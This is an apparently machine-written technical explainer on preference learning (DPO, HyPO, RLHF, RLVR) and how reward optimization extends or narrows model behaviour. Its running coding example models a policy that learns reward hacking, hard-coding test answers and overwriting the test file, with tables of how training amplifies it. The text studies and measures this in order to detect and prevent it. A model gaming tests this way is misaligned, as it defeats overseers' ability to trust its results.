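*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is a widely used method for learning from human preferences that is not reweighting, because some of its coefficients are negative. Each record has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With π_ref for the reference model, let

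m = β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)].

DPO minimizes −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Each training step follows

β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)],

so the rejected answer has a negative coefficient.

For a given reference model, the DPO loss on a pair of answers depends only on the ratio of π(y⁺) to π(y⁻). Suppose the reference model gives each of the two answers a probability of 40% and all other answers a total of 20%. A policy that gives the preferred answer 30% and the rejected answer 1% raises the ratio from 1 to 30, so its DPO loss is lower. But the preferred answer has become less likely, and the total for all other answers has grown from 20% to 69%. This change would raise the loss in likelihood training on the preferred answer. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers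 in practice. When that happens, the lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair.

Song and colleagues constructed an example with three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference model produces only y₁ and y₂, so preference data sampled from it can't include y₃. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. Song and colleagues suppose that this implied reward is nearly correct on y₁ and y₂, and ask how much probability the policy can give y₃.

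To put numbers on their construction, let the reference model give y₁ and y₂ 50% each, let their true rewards be 1 and 0, and let β be 1. The policy with the best reward after the KL penalty then gives them 73% and 27%. Now take a policy whose implied rewards are both too low by 0.1. It multiplies each probability by e^(−0.1), which gives about 66% and 24%. The remaining 10% goes to y₃. In general, if both implied rewards are too low by s, the share of y₃ is

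1 − e^(−s/β).

At β = 0.1, the same small error sends 63% of the probability to y₃.

This error doesn't affect the DPO loss, because both rewards are off by the same amount and their difference is still correct. More comparisons between y₁ and y₂ wouldn't help. The policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and its value after the KL penalty is minus infinity.

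The construction proves that accurate learning on the data does not rule out such a policy, but not that training will produce one. A real reference model gives y₃ some positive probability, which makes the KL divergence finite. But if that probability is tiny, the coverage coefficient is still too large for a useful guarantee.

### Coverage everywhere or only nearby

Song and colleagues compare DPO with the usual online form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to preference pairs and then optimize the reward with a KL penalty. Earlier work often treated the two methods as equivalent. Song and colleagues say this equivalence usually requires the implied reward to be correct for every possible answer, including answers that aren't in the dataset.

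They prove that DPO needs *global coverage*, meaning that the coverage coefficient relative to the reference model is finite for every possible policy. If the largest coefficient is C and the mean squared error of DPO's implied reward on the reference model's answers is ε, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε. The three-response case shows that no guarantee is possible without global coverage.

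Online RLHF needs less data coverage if its reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. Its target policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β), and that policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The coefficient C then only has to cover policies within this bound, which is 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

But a limited KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coefficient. A policy with a divergence below 2 can give 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference model produces about once in 5 billion attempts. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the coefficient is reasonably small for policies within the allowed divergence. Their theorem also assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference model's answers. A reward model can meet this condition and still greatly overrate a rare answer, which training on fresh samples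 can then reinforce. Song and colleagues suggest that their result explains why online methods are less prone to reward hacking, but the explanation covers only hacking that comes from poor coverage in the preference data.

A later analysis, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, shows that RLHF, DPO or a version of DPO with fresh samples can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent. When the true reward depends on only a few features, RLHF can need far fewer samples than DPO to learn a useful reward.

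### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a penalty on the current policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which it estimates by sampling answers from the current policy. These answers don't need labels or rewards, because they are only used to measure how far the policy has moved.

They tested HyPO by training two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the results are averages over three runs:

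| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL(policy ‖ reference model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

HyPO improved the win rate by four to six percentage points and reduced the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one. It also kept the divergence lower over five passes through the data, while DPO drifted further. HyPO's win rate was below published results for PPO, a standard online method. Training HyPO took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

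HyPO makes the trained model drift less from the reference model, but a divergence of 49 is still very large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. A typical summary from the trained model is about e⁴⁹ times as probable under that model as under the reference model.

In a second test, on general conversation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HyPO scored 30.7% and DPO 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that scores answers to instructions and adjusts for their length. HyPO also had a penalty on long answers in this test, so the gain may not come entirely from the KL penalty.

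### When leaving the data helps

Moving beyond the recorded answers can be useful, because the best answer may not be among them. The small model with one adjustable number d shows how a model can do this. It starts at d = 0, where A, B and C each have a probability of one third. Applying DPO to a record in which people preferred B to A makes d negative, which raises C's probability more than B's. At d = −4, A has about 2%, B about 12% and C about 87%. Both recorded answers have become less likely, and most of the probability is now on C, which people never compared with another answer.

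This is good if C has more of whatever made B better than A. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can find a better unrecorded answer this way if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the recorded answers vary enough to determine all the weights. They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and drew 10,000 preference pairs from only half of them. Both DPO and an online method made the best response, which was not in the data, more likely and the recorded preferred responses less likely.

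In another simulation, the 500 responses shared no features, so a comparison between two of them gave no information about the quality of any other. DPO still raised the average probability of responses outside the data, but without that information, the increase was as likely to favour bad responses as good ones.

Shared features can also mislead the model. In the coding case, the scorer ranks a program with hard-coded answers slightly above a correct one. If the model learns from such pairs that exploiting the tests is good, it may become more likely to overwrite the test file, which exploits them more thoroughly. Removing recorded hacks makes the model less likely to learn this lesson, though models can learn to hack even from data that contains no hacks.

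### Measuring departures from the data

Since the loss can't settle what a model does outside its records, a developer has to sample from the model:

1. Choose test tasks, some from the dataset and some new, and report them separately. Only the recorded tasks have a target to compare with.
2. List the kinds of behaviour to look for before reading any outputs. Almost every long answer is new as an exact text, so classify answers by what they do. Search the dataset for each kind.
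3. Sample from the starting model and the trained model with the same prompts and settings. Turn off decoding methods that exclude unlikely tokens, or they will hide rare behaviours.
4. Classify all the outputs without knowing which model produced them. Read a random selection of ordinary-looking ones by hand for kinds of behaviour that nobody listed.
5. Compare the rates. If an unrecorded behaviour is equally common in both models, the trained model probably inherited it. If it has become more common, training raised it, and an equally weighted model trained on the same records can show whether the weights were responsible.

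The frequency of behaviours already in the data also needs checking, because a trained model can depart from the target without doing anything new. In the coding case at β = 0.1, hard-coded answers make up 14% of the target, so a trained model that writes them 30% of the time on the recorded tasks has departed from it.

The number of samples needed depends on how rare the behaviour is and on whether the aim is to see it at all or to show that training made it more common. As with recorded files, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is about 3 divided by its rate. Showing that it became more common usually takes more samples. The last two columns of this table give the approximate number needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

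| Rate in the starting model | Samples to see it once | Samples per model to detect a doubling | Samples per model to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2,300 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 | 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 | 11,000 |

Suppose the starting model overwrites the test file in 1 of 10,000 samples and the trained model does so in 5 of 10,000. If both had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the rates differ. Nine overwrites against one would be much stronger evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

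These numbers are correct only if the samples are independent, every task allows the behaviour, and the classifier makes no mistakes. In 10,000 samples, a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary program in 1,000 produces about ten false alarms. At a rate of 0.01%, the same samples contain about one real overwrite, so someone has to read every flagged program.

The developer can compute the probability of a specific text under both models without sampling. This works even when the text is far too rare to appear in samples, but it leaves out every other text that does the same thing. For example, a program can overwrite a test file in many ways, and the developer needs the total probability of all of them.

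Even if 10,000 samples contain no overwrites, the true rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar coding tasks would overwrite the test file about 300 times.

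## Reaching behaviours the data lack by sampling afresh

If a model overwrites the test file on 300 of a million tasks during reward optimization, the scorer gives those programs full marks, and training makes the model more likely to overwrite the file again. The same behaviour in a deployed model would affect only those 300 tasks.

### The loop round by round

In each round, the current policy writes a batch of behaviours, training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the changed policy writes the next batch. To compare this with a fixed dataset, suppose that each round fits the policy exactly to its batch, using the weights exp(reward/β). Each round is then an ordinary reweighting, but of a distribution that the previous round has already changed. If the batches are large enough to contain every behaviour in proportion, the policy after n rounds is

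π_n(y) = π_0(y) exp(n r(y)/β) / Z_n,

where π_0 is the starting policy and Z_n makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the coding case, suppose the loop starts from the earlier policy that wrote the 1,000 records, and β is 0.1. Overwriting the test file scores 0.1 more than a correct solution, so each round multiplies its odds relative to a correct solution by e, or about 2.7. Hard-coded answers score 0.05 more than a correct solution, so each round multiplies their odds by about 1.6.

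| Round | Correct | Hard-coded | Overwrites | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.355 |
| 1 | 85.5% | 14.1% | 0.12% | 0.905 |
| 3 | 68.6% | 30.7% | 0.7% | 0.916 |
| 5 | 43.6% | 53.1% | 3.2% | 0.930 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 68.7% | 18.7% | 0.953 |
| 11 | 1.8% | 44.2% | 54.0% | 0.976 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.995 |

Failed attempts make up the rest and almost vanish after the first round. Correct solutions are most common after round 1. Hard-coded answers overtake them at round 5, and overwriting does so at round 8, then becomes the most common behaviour at round 11. The mean proxy reward also passes 0.95 at round 8. No weighting of the records could achieve this, because 0.95 is the highest reward in the file.

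Weighting the 1,000 fixed records by exp(11 × reward/0.1), as eleven rounds would have done, gives a target of about 96% hard-coded answers and 4% correct solutions, with no overwriting. The weights are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because overwriting has a probability of zero in the fixed records and one in 10,000 under the policy.

According to the formula, a single reweighting of π_0 at β = 0.1/11 would also produce 54% overwriting. But one overwrite would then weigh about 60,000 times as much as a correct solution, so 100,000 samples from π_0 would have an effective sample size of only about 34. In the loop, each batch comes from a policy that already produces high scores more often, so the weights within a batch stay close together. From the second round on, 1,000 fresh samples have an effective sample size of more than 900.

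In longer tasks, the loop also changes the situations in which the model trains. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls the prompt plus everything written so far a *state*. Fine-tuning on a dataset always uses that dataset's states, while reinforcement learning uses the states that the current model reaches, which change with every update. If a coding agent learns to open the test file, it will next train on states where the file is open, and these may be rare or missing in the dataset.

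Reaching these new states is not always worth the effort. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 47.2%, while a mild run of ordinary fine-tuning on good recorded solutions raised it to 51.2%. Neither method had much effect on two tests of other abilities.

### Finding the behaviour in the first place

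The calculation above assumes that every batch contains overwrites in the right proportion. At a rate of one in 10,000, a first batch of 1,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of containing one, and a first batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A fixed dataset that missed the behaviour will never contain it, but the loop draws new samples in each round. If the rate stayed the same, eleven rounds of 1,000 samples would have a 67% chance of producing at least one overwrite.

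Sampling an overwrite early by chance also speeds up its spread. One overwrite in a batch of 1,000 is ten times the true rate, and the training update depends on the rate in the batch. If the first batch contained one, overwriting would overtake correct solutions at about round 6 instead of round 8.

Real training runs draw far more samples than this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model for 1,000 updates with 2,048 new answers per update, about two million in all. If its rate stayed the same and every task allowed it, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would turn up about 200 times in such a run, while one that occurs once in 10²³ answers would not turn up.

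A behaviour that is never sampled appears in no update, so the reward can't reinforce it directly. It may even become less likely, because raising the probability of other behaviours leaves less for it. Rare behaviours are also at a disadvantage when they are sampled. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, worked out the average effect of a policy-gradient step when each option v has its own softmax score. Rearranged slightly, the change in that score is

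η π(v) [ A(v) − Σ_u π(u) A(u) ],

where η is the step size and A(v), the *advantage*, measures how much better v scored than the other samples. The factor π(v) makes the change tiny for rare options. If we use the rewards from the coding case as A, the first step raises the score of correct solutions about 1,700 times as much as that of overwriting, even though overwriting earns more. The exponential rounds in the table have no such handicap, since they multiply a behaviour's probability by the same factor however rare it is. With ordinary policy gradients, overwriting would therefore take off much more slowly at first.

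Some methods partly make up for this by amplifying small differences in reward. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward of its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight has seven correct solutions, each with a reward of 0.9, and one overwrite with a reward of 1.0. The overwrite gets a coefficient of about 2.6 and each correct solution gets about −0.4, so training makes the correct solutions less likely. The coefficients would be the same if the overwrite had scored only 0.901.

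Training on related behaviours can raise the probability of a behaviour that has not yet been sampled. Suppose that a program must read the test file before it can hard-code answers or overwrite the file, and that every program that reads the file does one or the other. Under the earlier policy, about 2% of programs read the test file, and about 0.5% of those overwrite it. If training raises hard-coding to 53% of programs and leaves the choice after reading unchanged, overwriting rises from 0.01% to about 0.27%, although no overwrite has earned a reward. The next 1,000 samples would then have a 93% chance of including at least one overwrite.

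Reweighting a fixed dataset can also spread probability to related behaviours, but it does not then sample the new behaviour and reward it.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the loop can travel. The objective is then

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

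Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β), which is also VAR's target policy.

The optimum has the same form as an exponentially weighted dataset, but the weights apply to the reference model's outputs instead of the records. It can therefore produce any output the reference model can, which is a much wider range than the dataset contains.

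A behaviour can be within a wide support and still be rare. If the earlier policy is the reference model and β is 0.1, the optimum is the round 1 row of the table, where overwriting has a probability of 0.12%. Longer training can't improve the objective by raising that probability further. For overwriting to reach 54%, β would have to be about 0.009.

Each later row is also an optimum at β = 0.1, but the penalty is measured from the previous round's policy. Replacing the reference model with the current policy therefore lets the policy move another step away from where it began. The training of ProRL, a series of small reasoning models that *The Invisible Leash* examines, combined a KL penalty with periodic resets of this kind, so how far such a run can go depends on more than the value of β.

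Without a penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the behaviours with the highest reward, whether or not the data contain them. In the coding case, the model would overwrite the test file every time.

The formula is simpler when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference model's answers to a task are correct with total probability c, then under the optimum they are correct with probability

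c e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c e^(1/β)).

At β = 0.1, a success rate of 1% rises to 99.6%, and one in a million rises to about 2%. *The Invisible Leash* proves that this reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. A model at the optimum would therefore be at least as likely as the reference model to solve any given task, whether in one attempt or a thousand, but trained models often are not.

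### Whether training gives language models new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reward optimization gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For a task with success rate s, it is 1 − (1 − s)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a task, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include a correct one:

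1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two tasks on 1% of attempts, and training produces a model that always solves the first and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

*The Invisible Leash* compares which questions models solve before and after RLVR. A question counts as solved if at least one sampled answer passes the check. The questions cover mathematics, science, logic, factual knowledge and programming. For most models, the researchers sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 to most others. They tested OLMo-2 only on mathematics, with 256 answers per question.

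| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons, including the four not shown here. Sampling chance affects both columns alike, so it can't explain a ratio as uneven as 175 to 48. The researchers also ran a check that doesn't depend on sampling from the trained model. They measured the probability ProRL assigned to reasoning written by two stronger models for questions it had lost. On lost questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the typical token probability in one set of this reasoning fell from about 59% to 47%.

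The losses came with large gains in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but within 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses, because the checks often look only at the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right one with a probability above 99.9%. A model that stops guessing will no longer solve the questions it got right only by luck, even if it reasons as well as before.

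Zero observed successes do not show that the probability of success is zero either. On a set of dice problems, ProRL's starting model solved none in four attempts, 2% in eight, 48% in 1,024 and all of them in 8,192. A researcher who stopped at four attempts could have mistaken solving any of them for a new ability. Even after 8,192 failures on one question, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.04%. The starting model therefore succeeds rarely or never on the 48 questions that only ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved, and the counts are not enough to determine which.

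*The Invisible Leash* also compares supervised fine-tuning with reward optimization on the same dataset, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the reward method and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model. With 256 attempts per question, fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solved questions on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 67% and DAPO 55%, compared with 63% for the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can thus extend what a model solves further than reward optimization does, if the dataset contains solutions that the model would rarely find by itself.

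#### Mazes that the starting model never solved

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from a task the model almost never solved before training. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text, to solve pictured mazes by writing the exact sequence of moves (up, down, left or right) from start to goal. They used GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of at most five steps and two turns, then tested the model on paths of up to ten steps and four turns.

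The starting model solved 0% of mazes with at least five steps or at least two turns, even with 512 attempts. The trained model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. The researchers extended the path-length comparison to 1,024 attempts per maze. The table also includes the success rate of someone who knows how many moves are needed but chooses each at random.

| Steps | Random moves | Starting model, 1 attempt | Starting model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1,024 attempts |
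|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.1% | 69% | 61.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 32% | 27.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 17% | 29.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shen and colleagues take the zeros to mean that valid solutions are effectively absent from the starting model. The model clearly improved, including on six-step and seven-step mazes, which were longer than any in training. But even after 1,024 failures on one maze, the starting model's success rate there could still be 0.3%. The correct answer to a five-step maze is also only five words long, and random moves would find it about once in 1,024 tries. The starting model did no better than random moves on one-step mazes and worse on those with two to four steps,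 so it had little or no skill at the task, but the answers were easy to produce.

The reward's design helps explain how training raised the scores above zero. The researchers expected that a reward for complete solutions alone might never be earned, so they also gave credit for every correct move before the first mistake, which let the model learn from partial solutions long before it produced a complete one. Ignoring a multiplier for turns, a complete five-step path earned 1.0, four correct moves 0.4, and two 0.2. Training also included one-step and two-step mazes, which the model could already solve some of the time.

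To give this partial credit, the reward function must compare each answer with the correct path. A checker that tested only whether the model had reached the goal would provide much less information. In the coding case, a scorer that gave partial credit for reading the test file and then for opening it to write would lead a policy to overwrite the file far sooner than one that rewarded only the finished hack.

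Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting model on the maze dataset without reinforcement learning, and compared all three models on real maps. On trail maps, where a score of 1.0 means the shortest route and higher is worse, the starting model scored 2.29, the fine-tuned model 1.90 and the model trained with GRPO 1.47. On long questions about transit maps, the starting model's accuracy was 6.0%, the fine-tuned model's 4.1% and the GRPO model's 7.5%. The GRPO model, which was trained on its own attempts, did best in both tests, though the differences on the transit maps are small.

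#### How rare solutions get lost

If the exact optimum never lowers pass@k, something else must cause the losses that *The Invisible Leash* counts. Zhou argues that training often fails to sample rare correct answers in time to reinforce them. If a model solves a task on 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing no correct one. At a success rate of 0.2%, the chance is 98%. When all eight answers fail, subtracting the mean reward in GRPO makes every coefficient zero, so the model learns nothing about that task from the group. Meanwhile, updates from other tasks change the model's shared parameters and make its usual answers more likely. The rare correct answer may then become too unlikely to be sampled again.

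Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, using three random seeds. With 256 answers per problem, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between seeds. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell much more, by 39 percentage points, on those that the starting model solved on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Among these, the trained model no longer solved an average of 654 problems that the starting model had solved.

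The figure of 654 is hard to reconcile with another in the same work, which gives only 201 lost problems across all levels of difficulty. Where the losses occur fits the proposed mechanism, but their number is uncertain. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could also still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, so it may still solve some of the "lost" problems, but less often.

To test the explanation, Zhou sampled eight answers from the starting model for each training problem. If none was correct, Zhou replaced the reward on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%, and pass@256 reached 73.0%. In a single run, a KL penalty on all problems gave a pass@1 of 23.8% and a pass@256 of 70.3%. Protecting the rare solutions helped, but it did not produce solutions to problems the starting model could not solve.

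The same mechanism can remove a rare hack. If overwriting occurs once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight will contain it, and training on other behaviours may make it rarer before it is rewarded. When sampling finds the hack early enough, its rate rises steadily, as in the coding table. A developer can't predict from the starting rate alone whether a run will amplify the hack or lose it.

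#### Whether longer training reverses the losses

Yao and colleagues propose that the two sides of the dispute are describing different stages of the same process, in which training first narrows what a model can do and, if it runs long enough, can later widen it. They simulated a policy with three options: a common one with a moderate reward, a rare one with a higher reward, and a common one with no reward. At first, training moves probability from the unrewarded option to the moderate one, while the best option hardly changes because it is rarely sampled. Once the moderate option dominates, its probability grows more slowly. Whenever the best option is then sampled, it scores above average and the moderate option scores below, so probability shifts to the best one.

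In this account, the policy has to keep sampling the rare option throughout the first stage. Yao and colleagues therefore tested a version of GRPO that updates only on answers that scored below average. Lowering these spreads their probability over the alternatives instead of concentrating it on answers that have already succeeded. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it with up to 256 attempts:

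| Benchmark | Measure | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO, below-average answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 6.4% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | pass@1 | 28.1% | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | pass@256 | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the increase from 46.7% to 66.7% is six problems. The starting model could have missed some of them by chance, since a problem it solves on 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so a model that varies its guesses will get almost every question right at least once in 256 attempts. The drop to 90.6% suggests that GRPO made the model keep choosing the same wrong option on some questions.

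These results support the idea that preserving variety protects pass@k. They are weaker evidence that long training eventually reaches new solutions, and *The Invisible Leash* reports evidence against this. In a 300-step run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two benchmarks showed small net gains partway through but ended with net losses. On a third, lost questions rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while gained questions fell from 13 to 5. ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long to encourage exploration, and it still lost more questions than it gained. If the second stage occurs in language models, longer training alone doesn't reliably produce it.

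### Combining skills the model already has

A model may have every skill that a task requires and still almost never combine them. *The Invisible Leash* suggests that some of ProRL's gains came from learning to combine skills, because several of the tasks on which it improved need a series of steps that the starting model could do separately. It also suggests that some gains came from learning to write answers in the format the checker requires. The researchers corrected for many formatting errors before counting, so format is unlikely to explain all the gains.

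*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) examines this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Every solution can be drawn as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and combined smaller calculations into tree shapes they had not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, uneven ones. Among trees of the same depth, they continued to have trouble with those that had most of the calculation in the right-hand branch.

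Training on combined problems also helps models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with models trained the same way on prompts that combine two problems, and tests both on prompts that combine three. For models with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy over eight attempts was 40% after training on ordinary problems and 69% after training on combined ones. For models with 30 billion, it was 58% and 78%. The models trained on ordinary problems could already solve many of the test prompts, so training on combined problems improved an existing ability.

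*Select and Improve* (2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when its recorded examples never combine them. The problems are chains of small algebra exercises in which each result feeds into the next. Researchers first fine-tuned models on recorded examples, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five exercises. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these chains when the recorded examples included some two-exercise chains. It did not improve performance when the examples included only single exercises, even though the model could solve each exercise separately.

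In these experiments, the loop had something to build on only if the data included a few two-part chains. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and concludes that the outcome depends on the setting. The results may differ because the starting models differ in how often they happen to produce a working combination, and the reward can only reinforce combinations that appear in the samples. The question remains open. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) notes that researchers know much less about how reinforcement learning affects such combinations than about how fine-tuning or examples in the prompt do.

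## Specifying the objective by weights or by a reward

### Two scorers that agree on every record

Suppose the developer in the coding case replaces the old scorer, r_A, with a repaired one, r_B, that restores the original test file before running the tests. A program that overwrites the file now scores 0 instead of 1.0, and every other program keeps its score.

None of the 1,000 records overwrites the file, so each record gets the same weight from both scorers, whatever formula turns scores into weights. If two runs start from the same model and take the records in the same order, their gradients will match at every step and they will end with the same model, so the bug in r_A has no effect on training.

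With fresh sampling, the two gradients differ by

Σ_y π(y) [r_A(y) − r_B(y)] ∇ log π(y).

Only overwriting contributes to this sum, in proportion to how often the current policy does it. A first batch of 1,000 samples will probably contain no overwrites, in which case both scorers produce the same update and a developer comparing them on that batch would see no difference. But after eleven rounds of the idealized loop, the policy trained with r_A overwrites the file 54% of the time, while the one trained with r_B almost never does.

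The repair doesn't help with hard-coded answers, which still score 0.95. After eleven rounds with r_B, they make up 96% of the policy's programs, the same share as when the equivalent weights are applied to the fixed records. A developer who uses weights has to score only the 1,000 recorded programs correctly, and someone can read them all, but one who uses a reward has to score correctly any program the policy may come to write, including kinds that nobody has seen.

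A KL penalty makes this requirement less strict. At the optimum under the penalty, the odds of behaviour y against behaviour z are

π*(y)/π*(z) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)] exp((r(y) − r(z))/β).

The reference policy writes correct solutions 2,000 times as often as it overwrites the file, so at β = 0.1 overwriting becomes more common than correct solutions only if it scores at least 0.76 higher. Without a penalty, any higher score is enough. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward provides the evidence. A behaviour that is very rare under the prior can therefore stay rare even if the reward moderately overrates it.

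The prior matters less as β shrinks. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with four states and an optimizer whose power works like 1/β. At power 1, the two highest-valued states gain probability, but at power 10 only the highest-valued state does. Under strong optimization, the result depends almost entirely on whether the top-scoring behaviour is good.

A model trained on the records may still overwrite the file at some rate, but the choice of scorer doesn't affect that rate. However, errors about unrecorded behaviours can affect training when an algorithm estimates the value of actions missing from the data, as many offline reinforcement learning algorithms do.

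### What the choice of data specifies

Weights can't specify a good behaviour that is missing from the data. Suppose the developer most wants correct programs that come with a note on anything the task leaves unclear. If no record has such a note, training is the same whether the scorer gives these programs 1.0 or 0. In reward optimization, a score of 1.0 affects training as soon as the policy samples such a program.

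Someone has to write examples of these programs to specify them through the dataset. If the developer added one example with a score of 1.0 to each of the 20 tasks, these programs would make up about 19% of the target at β = 0.1. This would change the objective without changing the scorer. Likewise, two teams that apply the same scorer to different datasets are training towards different targets.

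Leaving a behaviour out of the dataset has the same effect on the target as giving it a weight of zero, whether or not anyone intended it. This is useful for excluding hacks nobody has thought of, but it also excludes any good behaviours missing from the dataset. A team that deletes every conversation in which a model failed to answer a question may also delete every example of a model admitting it doesn't know.

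Reweighting also preserves the proportions in the data among solutions with the same score. Suppose 190 of the 200 correct solutions use a library whose licence forbids commercial use, and the score doesn't depend on the licence. All correct solutions have the same weight, so 95% of the correct solutions in the target use the library at every value of β. Reward optimization with a KL penalty can preserve the same kind of bias from the reference model, so a developer would have to check the reference model's outputs instead of the dataset.

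### Good policies from wrong rewards

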